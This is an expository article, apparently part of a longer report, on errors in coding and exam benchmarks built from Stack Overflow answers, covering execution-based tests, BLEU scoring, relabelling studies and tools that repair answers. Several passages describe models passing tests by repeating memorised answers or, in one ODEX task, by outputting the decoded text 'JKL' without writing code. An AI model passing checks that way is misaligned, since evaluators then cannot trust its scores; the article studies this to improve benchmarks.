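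The ratings also depend on the judge. On questions about the Java projects, Claude rated its own answers 5.88 on average, and GPT-4o rated the same answers 7.21. This difference is larger than the drop in ratings of Claude's answers after the cutoff, but it can't easily explain the drop, because the same judges rated the older and newer answers.

A model that has memorised a wrong accepted answer can earn marks by repeating it. Even correct memorised answers can change how models rank. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 1.2 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StackEval and 4.7 points behind it on StackUnseen, though the two may also differ in how well they handle newer software.

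Benchmark builders could avoid memorised answers by using only questions posted after the training cutoff of every model they test. But Stack Overflow now receives few new questions, and builders can use only those with an accepted answer.

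## Running the code: what execution-based checks repair and what they miss

Execution-based evaluation can pass a correct program that an LLM judge would mark down for differing from the accepted answer. But someone first has to turn the forum post into a runnable program, and most posts need a lot of work.

### How much of the code runs

In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) tested about three million snippets from accepted answers in the April 2014 data dump. They first checked whether each snippet parsed, that is, followed the grammar of its language. They then tried to run the Python and JavaScript snippets that had parsed. For Java and C#, they checked whether the snippets compiled (could be translated into a form that the computer can execute).

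| Language | Snippets | Parsed | Ran or compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 527,774 | 76.2% | 25.6% ran |
| JavaScript | 816,227 | 65.9% | 20.0% ran |
| C# | 810,829 | 16.0% | 0.1% compiled |
| Java | 914,974 | 3.9% | 1.0% compiled |

Most failures came from missing code, not wrong code. Java statements must be inside a class, for instance, and answerers rarely write one. When Yang and colleagues excluded single-word snippets and automatically added a class and missing semicolons to the rest, the share of Java snippets that parsed rose from 6% to 19%. In Python, the most common error when running snippets was an undefined name. One accepted answer about finding keys in a dictionary failed because it used the variable `keySet` without defining it.

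A snippet can also run without answering the question. Yang and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen Python snippets that ran, and only 8 (16%) answered the question correctly and completely. Of the 50, 32 were single words, such as a function name formatted as code in the middle of a sentence. In a new sample of 50 snippets longer than one line, 33 answered the question and another 12 were correct but incomplete. The remaining 5 (10%, Wilson interval 4% to 21%) fell into neither group.

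Newer figures for Java are higher but lead to the same conclusion. *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality* (2026) found that 53% of 184,903 Java snippets parsed and 4.6% compiled. The difference probably comes from how the snippets were collected or parsed, since posts are unlikely to have changed that much.

### One item on its way to a test

Before writing a test, a benchmark builder has to find the part of the answer that solves the problem. Yin, Deng and colleagues did this by hand in *Learning to Mine Aligned Code and Natural Language Pairs from Stack Overflow* (2018), the work behind CoNaLa, a dataset that pairs short requests with the code that fulfils them. From 418 Python questions, they kept the 152 that asked how to do something. In the three highest-scoring answers to each, they marked the code that solved the problem and ignored printed output and other text. In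 almost 70% of cases, that code was only part of a longer block.

This gave them 577 pairs. They removed 50 that they were unsure about or whose code did not parse. They warn that it can be hard to tell a wrong solution from an unusual one that works, so some wrong code may remain.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation*, wrote tests for pairs from CoNaLa and from MCoNaLa, a similar dataset in Spanish, Japanese and Russian. Their benchmark, ODEX, has 945 tasks, 1,707 tests and code that uses 79 libraries. In one task, the model has to double every value in a dictionary, a Python structure that links names to values. The mined solution is a single line that refers to a dictionary called `my_dict`, so it fails when run alone. Annotators make such a line testable in four steps:

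1. They wrap it in a function, with `my_dict` as the input.
2. They list the libraries it needs, in this case none.
3. They write tests, each with an input, the expected output and an assertion, a statement that raises an error if the actual output is different.
4. They run the mined solution and keep only tests that it passes.

The finished item looks roughly like this (the test values are invented):

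```python
def f(my_dict):
    my_dict.update((x, y * 2) for x, y in list(my_dict.items()))
    return my_dict

assert f({"a": 1, "b": 5}) == {"a": 2, "b": 10}
```

A model that goes through the dictionary in a loop and doubles each value passes as well, although its code looks quite different.

Some tasks need a looser test. If the code picks random whole numbers from 3 to 5, the test checks only that each result is in that range. If the code sends a web request, the test simulates a successful reply instead of contacting the server.

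The four annotators, all computer science students, could open the original Stack Overflow post and were told to fix any error in the mined code with the smallest possible change. Wang and colleagues do not say how many solutions needed fixing or how many pairs the annotators dropped. ODEX contains 506 of MCoNaLa's 896 pairs, but the other 390 were not necessarily faulty, because the annotators may never have tried them.

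### Rewriting the question as well

In *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) changed the questions as well as the answers. They started with questions about seven Python data-science libraries, limited to those with at least one vote, 1,000 views and an accepted answer. They sampled 4,500 of these, kept 451 and added 549 variants to reach 1,000 problems. For the reference solutions, they edited high-scoring replies until the code ran.

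This editing uncovered at least one wrong answer. A user wanted to find table columns whose names contain "spike" but are not exactly "spike". The top-voted answer, with a score of 367, did not check the second condition. Lai and colleagues corrected the solution and added a test for it.

Each problem has 1.6 tests on average. About a fifth of the problems also restrict how the code is written, for example by banning loops where the question asks for something faster. The work took five people about 1,200 hours, or 72 minutes per problem, compared with the about 25 minutes Verdi and colleagues needed to check a snippet by reading it.

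Lai and colleagues also checked how often their tests were wrong by reading 2,800 programs that Codex-002, an early OpenAI coding model, wrote for 70 of the problems.

| Kind of mistake | Rate |
|---|---|
| Passing programs that were wrong | 1.8% |
| Failing programs that were right | 0.5% |
| Problems whose tests passed at least one wrong program | 5.7% |
| Problems whose tests failed at least one right program | 5.7% |

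Codex-002 scored 43.3% on DS-1000. At these rates, wrong programs that were accepted added about 0.8 points to its score and correct programs that were rejected took away about 0.3, a net gain of about half a point. The 5.7% is only 4 problems out of 70, with a Wilson interval of 2% to 14%.

The rate still compares well with APPS, a benchmark of programming-competition problems. Another research group found that for 60% of APPS problems, at least one wrong program passed the tests, even though APPS has about 13 tests per problem. The two groups used different models, but the gap suggests that a few carefully chosen tests can be better than many similar ones.

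The DS-1000 figures also depend on the kinds of mistakes Codex-002 made. A stronger model may fail in subtler ways that an average of 1.6 tests per problem does not catch. *DSCodeBench* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, criticises DS-1000 for vague problem statements and too little variety in its test inputs.

The variants make it harder for a model to pass by repeating a memorised answer. On 20 exercises from a widely copied set, Codex-002 was right 72.5% of the time. When Lai and colleagues changed what each exercise asked for, such as the smallest value instead of the largest, its accuracy fell to 23.6%. In 36% of cases the model still gave the answer to the original exercise. Similar changes to DS-1000 problems lowered its accuracy by only 9 points, perhaps because fewer copies of those answers exist online.

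### New solutions for old database problems

*SWE-SQL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) did not rely on the forum's answers. Its benchmark, BIRD-CRITIC, tests whether a model can repair faulty SQL, the language programs use to query and change databases. It has one set of 530 tasks for the database system PostgreSQL and another of 570 tasks across four systems.

Annotators took a user's broken query from Stack Overflow, worked out what the user wanted, and rebuilt the problem on a different database. They ran the broken query to confirm that it failed in the same way, then wrote a new solution and tests. Other annotators reviewed each task and put deliberate errors into the solution to check that the tests caught them. Annotators had to solve ten sample problems to join the project.

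| Model | PostgreSQL tasks | Tasks across four systems |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 38.9% | 33.3% |
| BIRD-Fixer, a 14-billion-parameter model trained for this work | 38.1% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 29.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.0% | 12.8% |

*Reimagining Text-to-SQL*, a November 2026 survey, still lists o3-mini's results as the best. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is weak evidence of what current models can do.

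BIRD-CRITIC still relies on a reference answer for 291 of its 530 PostgreSQL tasks, where it runs the model's query and the reference query on the same database and compares the results. An error in the reference query would therefore count against every model that avoided it. The comparison can also be strict. In a sample of 100 failed tasks, about 27% of failures involved output in the wrong form, such as an unexpected extra column, which some users would not have minded.

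### When text overlap and execution disagree

Before execution-based benchmarks became common, researchers often scored code with BLEU, a formula from machine translation that counts the short runs of words two texts share. In *Execution-based Evaluation for Data Science Code Generation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared BLEU with running each model's code and checking its output, using 534 tasks from data-science notebooks on GitHub.

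| Model | BLEU | Rank by BLEU | Correct output | Rank by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JuPyT5 | 35.3 | 1 | 31.6% | 1 |
| CodeGPT | 26.4 | 2 | 12.7% | 6 |
| PyMT5 | 25.7 | 3 | 19.7% | 3 |
| CodeGPT-adapted | 25.1 | 4 | 13.1% | 5 |
| GPT-neo 1.3B | 9.2 | 5 | 10.7% | 7 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 9.1 | 6 | 13.3% | 4 |
| Codex | 3.9 | 7 | 27.7% | 2 |
| GPT-neo 125M | 3.4 | 8 | 1.5% | 8 |

Codex ranks second to last by BLEU but second by whether its code gives the correct output. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned all the other models on similar notebooks, so those models had learned how notebook authors write, which raises BLEU scores even when the code gives the wrong result.

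ODEX shows the same problem with Stack Overflow code. On its English tasks, a Codex model with 12 billion parameters had a higher BLEU score than the smaller CodeGen 2.7B (31.3 against 18.2), but CodeGen passed the tests more often (35.2% against 31.9%).

Wang and colleagues also found almost no difference between the BLEU scores of programs that passed and programs that failed. The loop that doubles the values in a dictionary scored 4.8 out of 100. A wrong answer to another task scored 92.5 because it matched the reference except for using `re.match` instead of `re.findall`, which finds every match in a text.

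### Tests that inherit the answer's mistake

ODEX keeps a test only if the mined solution passes it. This rule catches careless tests, but it also removes any test that exposes a mistake in the solution, unless the annotator realises that the solution is at fault. For example, if somebody wrote a test for the "spike" question using the highest-scoring answer, the result would depend on the column names they chose and on where they got the expected output.

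| Test | Highest-scoring answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No column is called exactly "spike" | Passes | Passes |
| One column is called "spike", and the expected output comes from the question | Fails | Passes |
| One column is called "spike", and the expected output comes from running the answer | Passes | Fails |

In the last case the label error is still there, but it is now in the test, where it is harder to see. Deliberately breaking the solution, as the BIRD-CRITIC annotators did, does not reveal the error, because the test still rejects other mistakes. A second solution written from the question alone would help. If it fails the test, somebody has to find out whether that solution or the test is wrong.

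Having only a few tests per task also lets mistakes through. Wang and colleagues found that running one randomly chosen test per task gave nearly the same result as running them all (48.3% against 47.2% for the best model on the English tasks), and concluded that one is enough for most tasks. But ODEX has fewer than two tests per task on average, and the extra ones may repeat the first.

If a test has only one possible input, a model can pass it without writing a program. One ODEX task asks for code that decodes a particular string, and a model passed by giving the decoded text, "JKL". Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage of checking by execution, since the result is correct, but it is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to know whether the model can write the decoding code.

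### Old software in the test environment

Tests need fixed library versions, because an update could change their results. DS-1000 uses pandas 1.3.5, which was released before pandas deprecated `append`, so a model that uses `append` passes without a warning. Code that depends on a newer feature fails, although it might be the best answer for somebody who installs the library today. The benchmark can therefore favour models with out-of-date knowledge.

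Naming the library version in the question keeps its answer from going out of date, as in a DS-1000 problem whose asker says they use TensorFlow 2.10.0. For other questions, benchmark builders can rerun the reference solutions with current versions. A solution that works only with the old versions is probably obsolete, but somebody should read the failures because the test code may also use removed functions.

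### Code that works and is insecure

The trust-all code from the earlier section on expert readings would pass an ordinary test because it connects to the server. ODEX's simulated web requests are even less likely to expose the flaw, since they make no real connection and there is no certificate to check.

A test needs a second server to catch it. Suppose the task is to fetch a page from a developer's own test server, using a copy of that server's certificate. In the Python sketch below, `dev_server` and `impostor` are small servers on the test machine, each with a different home-made certificate.

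```python
def fetch(url, cert_file):
    return requests.get(url, verify=False).text  # accepts any certificate

def test_connects():
    assert fetch(dev_server.url, dev_server.cert_file) == "hello"

def test_refuses_impostor():
    try:
        fetch(impostor.url, dev_server.cert_file)
    except Exception:
        pass
    assert impostor.requests_received == 0
```

This version of `fetch` passes the first test and fails the second, because it sends its request to the impostor. With `verify=cert_file` instead, it trusts only the developer's certificate and passes both. The second test counts the requests that reach the impostor and ignores the type of error, since correct solutions that use other libraries may raise different errors. The first test is necessary because a function that always crashes would pass the second.

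A rule like those in DS-1000 could ban the text `verify=False`, which takes less work but misses other ways of switching off the certificate check. Either way, somebody has to think of the weakness in advance. The fixed list of faults that Chen and colleagues used for their reading would be a good starting point for Java, but each fault needs its own test.

### Questions with nothing to run

Lai and colleagues dropped more than half of the questions they considered for DS-1000 because those questions asked for an explanation. They also left out questions about hardware, software errors and exact running times. Yin and colleagues could use only 36% of the Python questions and 51% of the Java questions they examined.

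Execution-based benchmarks mostly cover the narrow questions whose accepted answers are probably the most reliable anyway. Questions about why a program behaves a certain way, or which of two designs is safer, still need a written reference answer or an expert.

### Tests that reject correct work

The audit of SWE-bench Verified, which lowered the benchmark's theoretical ceiling to about 84%, shows how often tests can fail correct code. Its tasks come from GitHub, where users report software problems and developers fix them. The benchmark runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. These tests come from the project itself, so they were written to check one particular fix, not every possible one.

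OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* had already described this problem in the original SWE-bench, where some tests were too specific and others were unrelated to the reported problem. The Verified version, released in August 2024, tried to remove such tasks. But OpenAI's February 2026 audit found that more than half of the tasks it checked still had tests that rejected working code. For example, a test might call a new function by the name the developers chose, although the problem report never mentions that name.

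The audit covered only tasks that models often failed, where overly strict tests are most likely to turn up. Overly lenient tests would mostly be among the tasks that models solved.

The DS-1000 tests rejected correct code much less often, at least when Codex-002 wrote it. They were designed to allow for several good solutions to the same question. They also avoided exact comparison where it would be unfair, accepting small rounding differences and using a statistical check for random output.

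OpenAI also found that models had been trained on solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks, which makes the strict tests more misleading. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can reproduce the exact function name and pass, while one that solves the problem independently may fail. An overly strict test can therefore reward memorization, just as a wrong reference answer can.

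## Relabelling: what changes when reference answers are checked again

When a question has no code to run, a benchmark builder can still repair its reference answer by relabelling, in which people or models check the answer again and correct or remove it. The best measurements of relabelling come from benchmarks of exam questions, school mathematics and reading tests.

### Fourteen experts and 5,700 exam questions

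MMLU is a multiple-choice exam for language models, with questions in 57 subjects that students collected from free online sources. Gema, Ong Jun Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions from each subject. The experts looked up the original source wherever they could find it, and asked the same things about every question:

1. Is the question clear?
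2. Are the answer options clear?
3. Is exactly one option correct?
4. Is it the option that MMLU marks as correct?

More than 9% of the 5,700 questions failed at one of these steps. The sample weights every subject equally, unlike MMLU, so the estimate for the whole benchmark is lower, at 6.49%. In virology, 57% of the questions were faulty, and about a third had a wrong reference answer. One wrong answer recommended sending army teams to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola. Many of the virology questions were easy, so the errors probably arose when somebody copied the questions from a textbook's quiz.

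The clean-up changed some rankings. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all 100 questions and first on the 43 sound ones. But with only 43 questions, each was worth 2.3 points, so a few answers could produce such a jump.

Another reported change cannot be right. Gema and colleagues write that GPT-4's accuracy on human sexuality fell from 0.91 to 0.43 once they dropped the faulty questions. Even if that subject had as many faulty questions as virology, and GPT-4 had matched the reference answer on all of them, its accuracy on the remaining questions would be at least 0.79.

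In law and formal logic, leading models matched the reference answer about as often on faulty questions as on sound ones, or more often. Gema and colleagues suspect the models had memorised the answers. But unclear questions also counted as faulty, and a model can match the reference on an unclear question without having memorised the answer, by reading the question as its writer did.

### Mostly bad questions, few wrong answers

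Vendrow and colleagues, who traced most apparent mistakes on SVAMP to faulty questions, cleaned 15 benchmarks and called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks. Not counting one set of questions about images, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions because of how they were written, and corrected the reference answers to only 26. The table covers some of the benchmarks, and its last two columns give the average number of mistakes per model.

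| Benchmark | Questions | Removed | Answer corrected | Mistakes before | Mistakes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts from several passages) | 250 | 66 | 6 | 26.4 | 2.3 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 28.4 | 6.6 |
| TabFact (checking statements against a table) | 200 | 27 | 3 | 17.3 | 4.3 |
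| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 20.5 | 19.5 |

The three reading sets lost the most questions, largely because many were too open for anyone to list every acceptable answer. On the high school mathematics questions, nearly all the apparent mistakes were real.

### Looking for questions that behave oddly

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used statistics to choose which questions experts should read. If a benchmark's average score measures a single ability, models that answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer the others correctly. For each question in nine benchmarks, they calculated how strongly success on it correlated with success on the others across 40 to 91 models. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious questions in each benchmark.

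On the benchmark where this worked best, the experts confirmed that 42 of the 50 questions (84%) were faulty. Those 50 were the most suspicious questions, so 84% isn't the benchmark's error rate. The study covers nine benchmarks and its 5% figure is for questions in GSM8K, although Stanford HAI says that the team examined thousands of benchmarks and that 5% of them could have serious flaws. Even for GSM8K, 5% looks too low, since the platinum annotations that Truong and colleagues used mark 88 of 997 questions (nearly 9%) as faulty.

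The experts also found 16 faulty GSM8K questions that the platinum check had missed. One faulty reference in GSM8K concerns a $20,000 car that loses value at "a constant rate of 21%" a year. The reference subtracts 21% of the original value each year and gets $7,400 after three years. The phrase usually means 21% of the remaining value, which gives about $9,861.

The grading program caused many of the other faults. It compared the last number in a model's response with the reference as text, so it marked $7.00 wrong if the reference was $7. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, checked its verdicts, and found that about 30 of the questions were faulty. By their percentages, 28 of these had grading faults, one was ambiguous, and one had a wrong reference answer. When a model disagrees with the reference, a builder should therefore check the grader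 before blaming the reference.

The best-known change of rank is DeepSeek-R1's rise from third lowest to second on GSM8K, apparently after the platinum revision. The grader's strictness about formats may explain part of the model's low starting rank. The differences at the top were tiny. DeepSeek-R1 made one mistake on the 274 cleaned questions, and five other models made two.

### What carries over to forum answers

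None of these relabelled benchmarks takes its answers from Stack Overflow or Reddit. The studies of forum answers in the earlier sections don't report models' scores on the same benchmark before and after correction, so we still have only estimates of how relabelling would affect a benchmark built on forum answers.

The error rates in these datasets don't carry over to forum answers, but some of the patterns probably do. Forum answers are free text, like the answers in the reading sets, so many acceptable answers will be missing from the references. Faulty questions may also outnumber faulty answers. MMLU's law questions don't specify that they are about US law, just as a Stack Overflow question may not specify that it is about the software version current when it was posted. Both can be repaired by adding the missing detail to the question.

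Forum answers are harder to check in one respect. The experts who relabelled MMLU could compare a reference answer with the textbook it came from, but an accepted answer comes from the thread itself, so comparing the two only shows whether the answer was copied correctly. The person checking has to use documentation, run the code, or know the subject.

People who know a subject may still misjudge claims about it. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD students judged claims in AI-written research reports on their own specialities. The researchers had secretly mixed in test claims with known answers, most of which contained a planted mistake. The students judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They then saw the verdicts and reasons of three increasingly strong AI systems, one per round, and decided each time whether to change their own verdicts. Their accuracy rose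 to 90.9%.

The three later rounds together took about a third of the experts' total time. On 22% of the hidden claims, an expert who had been wrong adopted a correct AI verdict, and on 3% an expert who had been right adopted a wrong one. People who relabel forum answers may therefore do better comparing two reasoned answers than judging one alone.

### Checking only where models disagree

Reading every item takes a lot of work, so many builders read only the items on which strong models disagree with the reference. The latest version of the benchmark *PHYSICS* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed figures for this. It contains 1,034 problems from PhD qualifying exams in physics. Language models did the checking under written rules in three main stages.

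| Stage | What the models checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Blind solving and audit | Every problem | Wrong reference answers in 245 of the 1,034 problems in the final set |
| Two models that agree with each other | 122 problems where both gave the same answer and it differed from the reference | 8 proposed errors, of which a second check confirmed 6 |
| Final review | Answers that all five leading models had missed | 75 problems to remove, 27 of them for a wrong reference answer |

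In the first stage, one model solved each problem without seeing the reference, a second compared the two answers, and a third reviewed the result. This corrected nearly a quarter of the problems in the final set.

The second stage used Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B, two models from the same family. On 301 problems, neither model had matched the reference answer, and on 168 of those they had given the same answer. Of the 122 problems that the models then solved from scratch, about one in 20 had a wrong reference. In most of the other cases, the two Qwen models had probably made the same mistake. The audit had already removed most errors, so this method would probably find more in an unchecked benchmark.

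The final review still found 27 problems with wrong references, perhaps because the five leading models were better at exposing them than the two Qwen models. The review also removed 75 problems that all five leading models had failed, which raised their scores. A model that solves 91% of the remaining 1,034 problems would have solved only about 85% of the earlier 1,109. The removal was justified, but the review did not check the models' apparent successes as closely.

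Huang and colleagues met the same problem when they tested their fact-checking program on other people's benchmarks. On Factcheck-Bench, the program agreed with the reference labels on 82.0% of claims. Experts then rejudged a set of the disputed claims in a blinded review, which is meant to keep people from deferring to an earlier verdict, and the program's estimated accuracy rose to 93.0%. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, it rose from 84.6% to 94.7% after an unblinded comparison with the supplied evidence.

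These estimates could only go up, because every claim on which the program and the label agreed still counted as correct. If both were wrong on 5% of the claims they agreed on in Factcheck-Bench, the program's accuracy would be about 89% instead of 93%. Huang and colleagues also attributed disagreements over ambiguous and subjective claims to the benchmark, so the program was not necessarily right about every claim rescored in its favour.

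### The errors that nobody examines

Rechecking only the references that models disagree with misses the wrong references that all the models repeat. If a share *e* of the references is wrong, and every screening model gives the same wrong answer as the reference on a share *s* of those, then a share *es* of all references is still wrong even after every rechecked error is corrected. These remaining errors favour models that make the same mistakes.

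Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and 100 of them have wrong reference answers. Models C and D both answer the other 900 correctly. On the 100, model D is always right, while model C repeats the site's mistake on 30 and is right on 70. The builder looks for wrong references with models that have learned the same mistakes as C, reads the 70 questions where those models disagree with the reference, and corrects all 70 references.

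| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score with the original references | 93% | 90% |
| Benchmark score after the clean-up | 100% | 97% |
| True score | 97% | 100% |

The clean-up removed 70 of the 100 errors and raised both scores, but C is still three points ahead when it should be three points behind. C also has a perfect score, which makes the benchmark look free of errors.

Truong and colleagues' statistical method doesn't solve this problem. A question with a wrong reference looks easy if every model matches that reference, and it looks like a good test of ability if mainly the stronger models do.

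The simplest remedy is to read a random sample of the items on which the models and the reference agree, large enough to give a useful interval. A builder can also recheck an answer that earlier models matched whenever a new model disagrees with it, as D does on the 30 questions. Huang and colleagues made this a rule in their benchmark. When a program disagrees with a label, an auditor reviews the program's evidence and decides before the program is scored. Each label has a written reason, and each release has a version number.

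### Repairing answers from their comments

Models can also help rewrite faulty answers, using readers' comments. Mai, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Answers*, built SOUP, which takes the code in a Java answer and one comment, and writes the updated code. They trained it on 62,664 cases, selected by another model, in which someone had apparently edited an answer to make a change a commenter had asked for.

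On cases it had not seen, SOUP reproduced the human edit exactly 25.6% of the time, compared with 2.1% for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). Exact matching understates SOUP's success, because an edit can differ from the human one and still solve the problem. The researchers read 38 genuine mismatches and found that seven did so.

SOUP worked best on comments that suggested an improvement, which matter least for a benchmark. In a sample with extra exact matches, it reproduced the edit for 28 of 33 such comments, but for only 14 of 41 comments that reported a weakness. Comments about weaknesses often called for larger changes or new features.

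Mai and colleagues chose 50 recent comments that clearly called for a change and submitted SOUP's edits to the live posts. Stack Overflow's reviewers, who did not know that a model had written the edits, accepted 21 (42%, Wilson interval 29% to 56%). One accepted edit corrected a program that reported success when it had failed, in an answer that nobody had edited since 2012. One rejected edit copied a commenter's example into the code as if it were the correction. Reviewers' acceptance is better evidence than an upvote, but it still depends on people reading the code.

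*Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback* (Bappon, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents AUTOCOMBAT, a tool that revises an answer's code and explanation in response to several comments at once and can also consult the question. The researchers tested it on 790 answers in four programming languages that somebody had revised after a comment, and concluded that its revisions came close to the human ones. They measured this mainly by similarity to the human version, which is a good measure only if the human version is right. In a survey of 58 practitioners, 84.5% said they would adopt or recommend the tool.

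AUTOCOMBAT is risky as an automatic repair for reference answers because its instructions require the model to apply a requested change even if it appears incorrect, and to follow the later comment when two conflict. A mistaken comment would therefore introduce a new label error. The test also left out comments that nobody had acted on, which are the ones a benchmark builder would need the tool for. Some of them may have been ignored because they were wrong.

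Both tools are more useful for finding problems than for resolving them. Commenters often supply the correction for an obsolete answer, so a draft revision based on the comments gives the checker a second answer to compare with the original. Revisions should stay in the benchmark's copy, since Stack Overflow doesn't allow AI-generated content.

### One item from start to finish

The following example is invented. In 2019 a user asked how to download a table from the company's server and add its rows to an existing pandas table. The download stopped with a certificate error, because the company signs its own certificates. The asker accepted this answer:

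```python
text = requests.get(url, verify=False).text
df = df.append(pd.read_csv(io.StringIO(text)))
```

A builder who wants to use the question today could check it in five steps.

1. Stamp the item with the dates of the answer and its last edit, the date of the data dump, and the software versions that the benchmark will use. Add the version to the question, for example "I use pandas 3.0", and run the accepted answer on it. This one fails, because pandas no longer has `append`. Read the comments too, and keep them with the item.

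2. Get a second answer from somebody who has not seen the accepted one, or from a model that is unlikely to share its mistakes. Save it before comparing the two. Suppose that the second answer replaces `append` with `concat` but also contains `verify=False`, because the asker's certificate error suggests it. The comparison exposes the obsolete function and misses the insecure setting.

3. Check security separately, even where the two answers agree. A fixed list of faults, like the one that Chen and colleagues used for Java, would include code that accepts any certificate. The test with an impostor server would catch it as well.

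4. Write down what every correct answer must do, and give several examples. Here the code must add the rows, run on pandas 3.0 and keep checking the server's certificate. The main reference could be:

```python
text = requests.get(url, verify="company-ca.pem").text
df = pd.concat([df, pd.read_csv(io.StringIO(text))])
```

`company-ca.pem` holds the certificate the company uses to sign its other certificates. An equally good answer could put the file's path in an environment variable that `requests` reads, or advise the company to get a certificate from a recognised authority. The prompt for an LLM judge should include the requirements and all the examples, and tell it to accept other solutions that meet the requirements and reject any that turn off certificate checking.

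5. Correct the item if the question is clear and somebody can establish the answer, and remove it if the answer depends on a detail that nobody can recover. Either way, a second person should confirm the decision, since the second check in Zhao and colleagues' screen rejected two of the eight proposed errors. Save the old answer and the reason for the change, give the benchmark a new version number, and score the same models on both versions. That would supply the before-and-after comparison that benchmarks built from forum answers lack.
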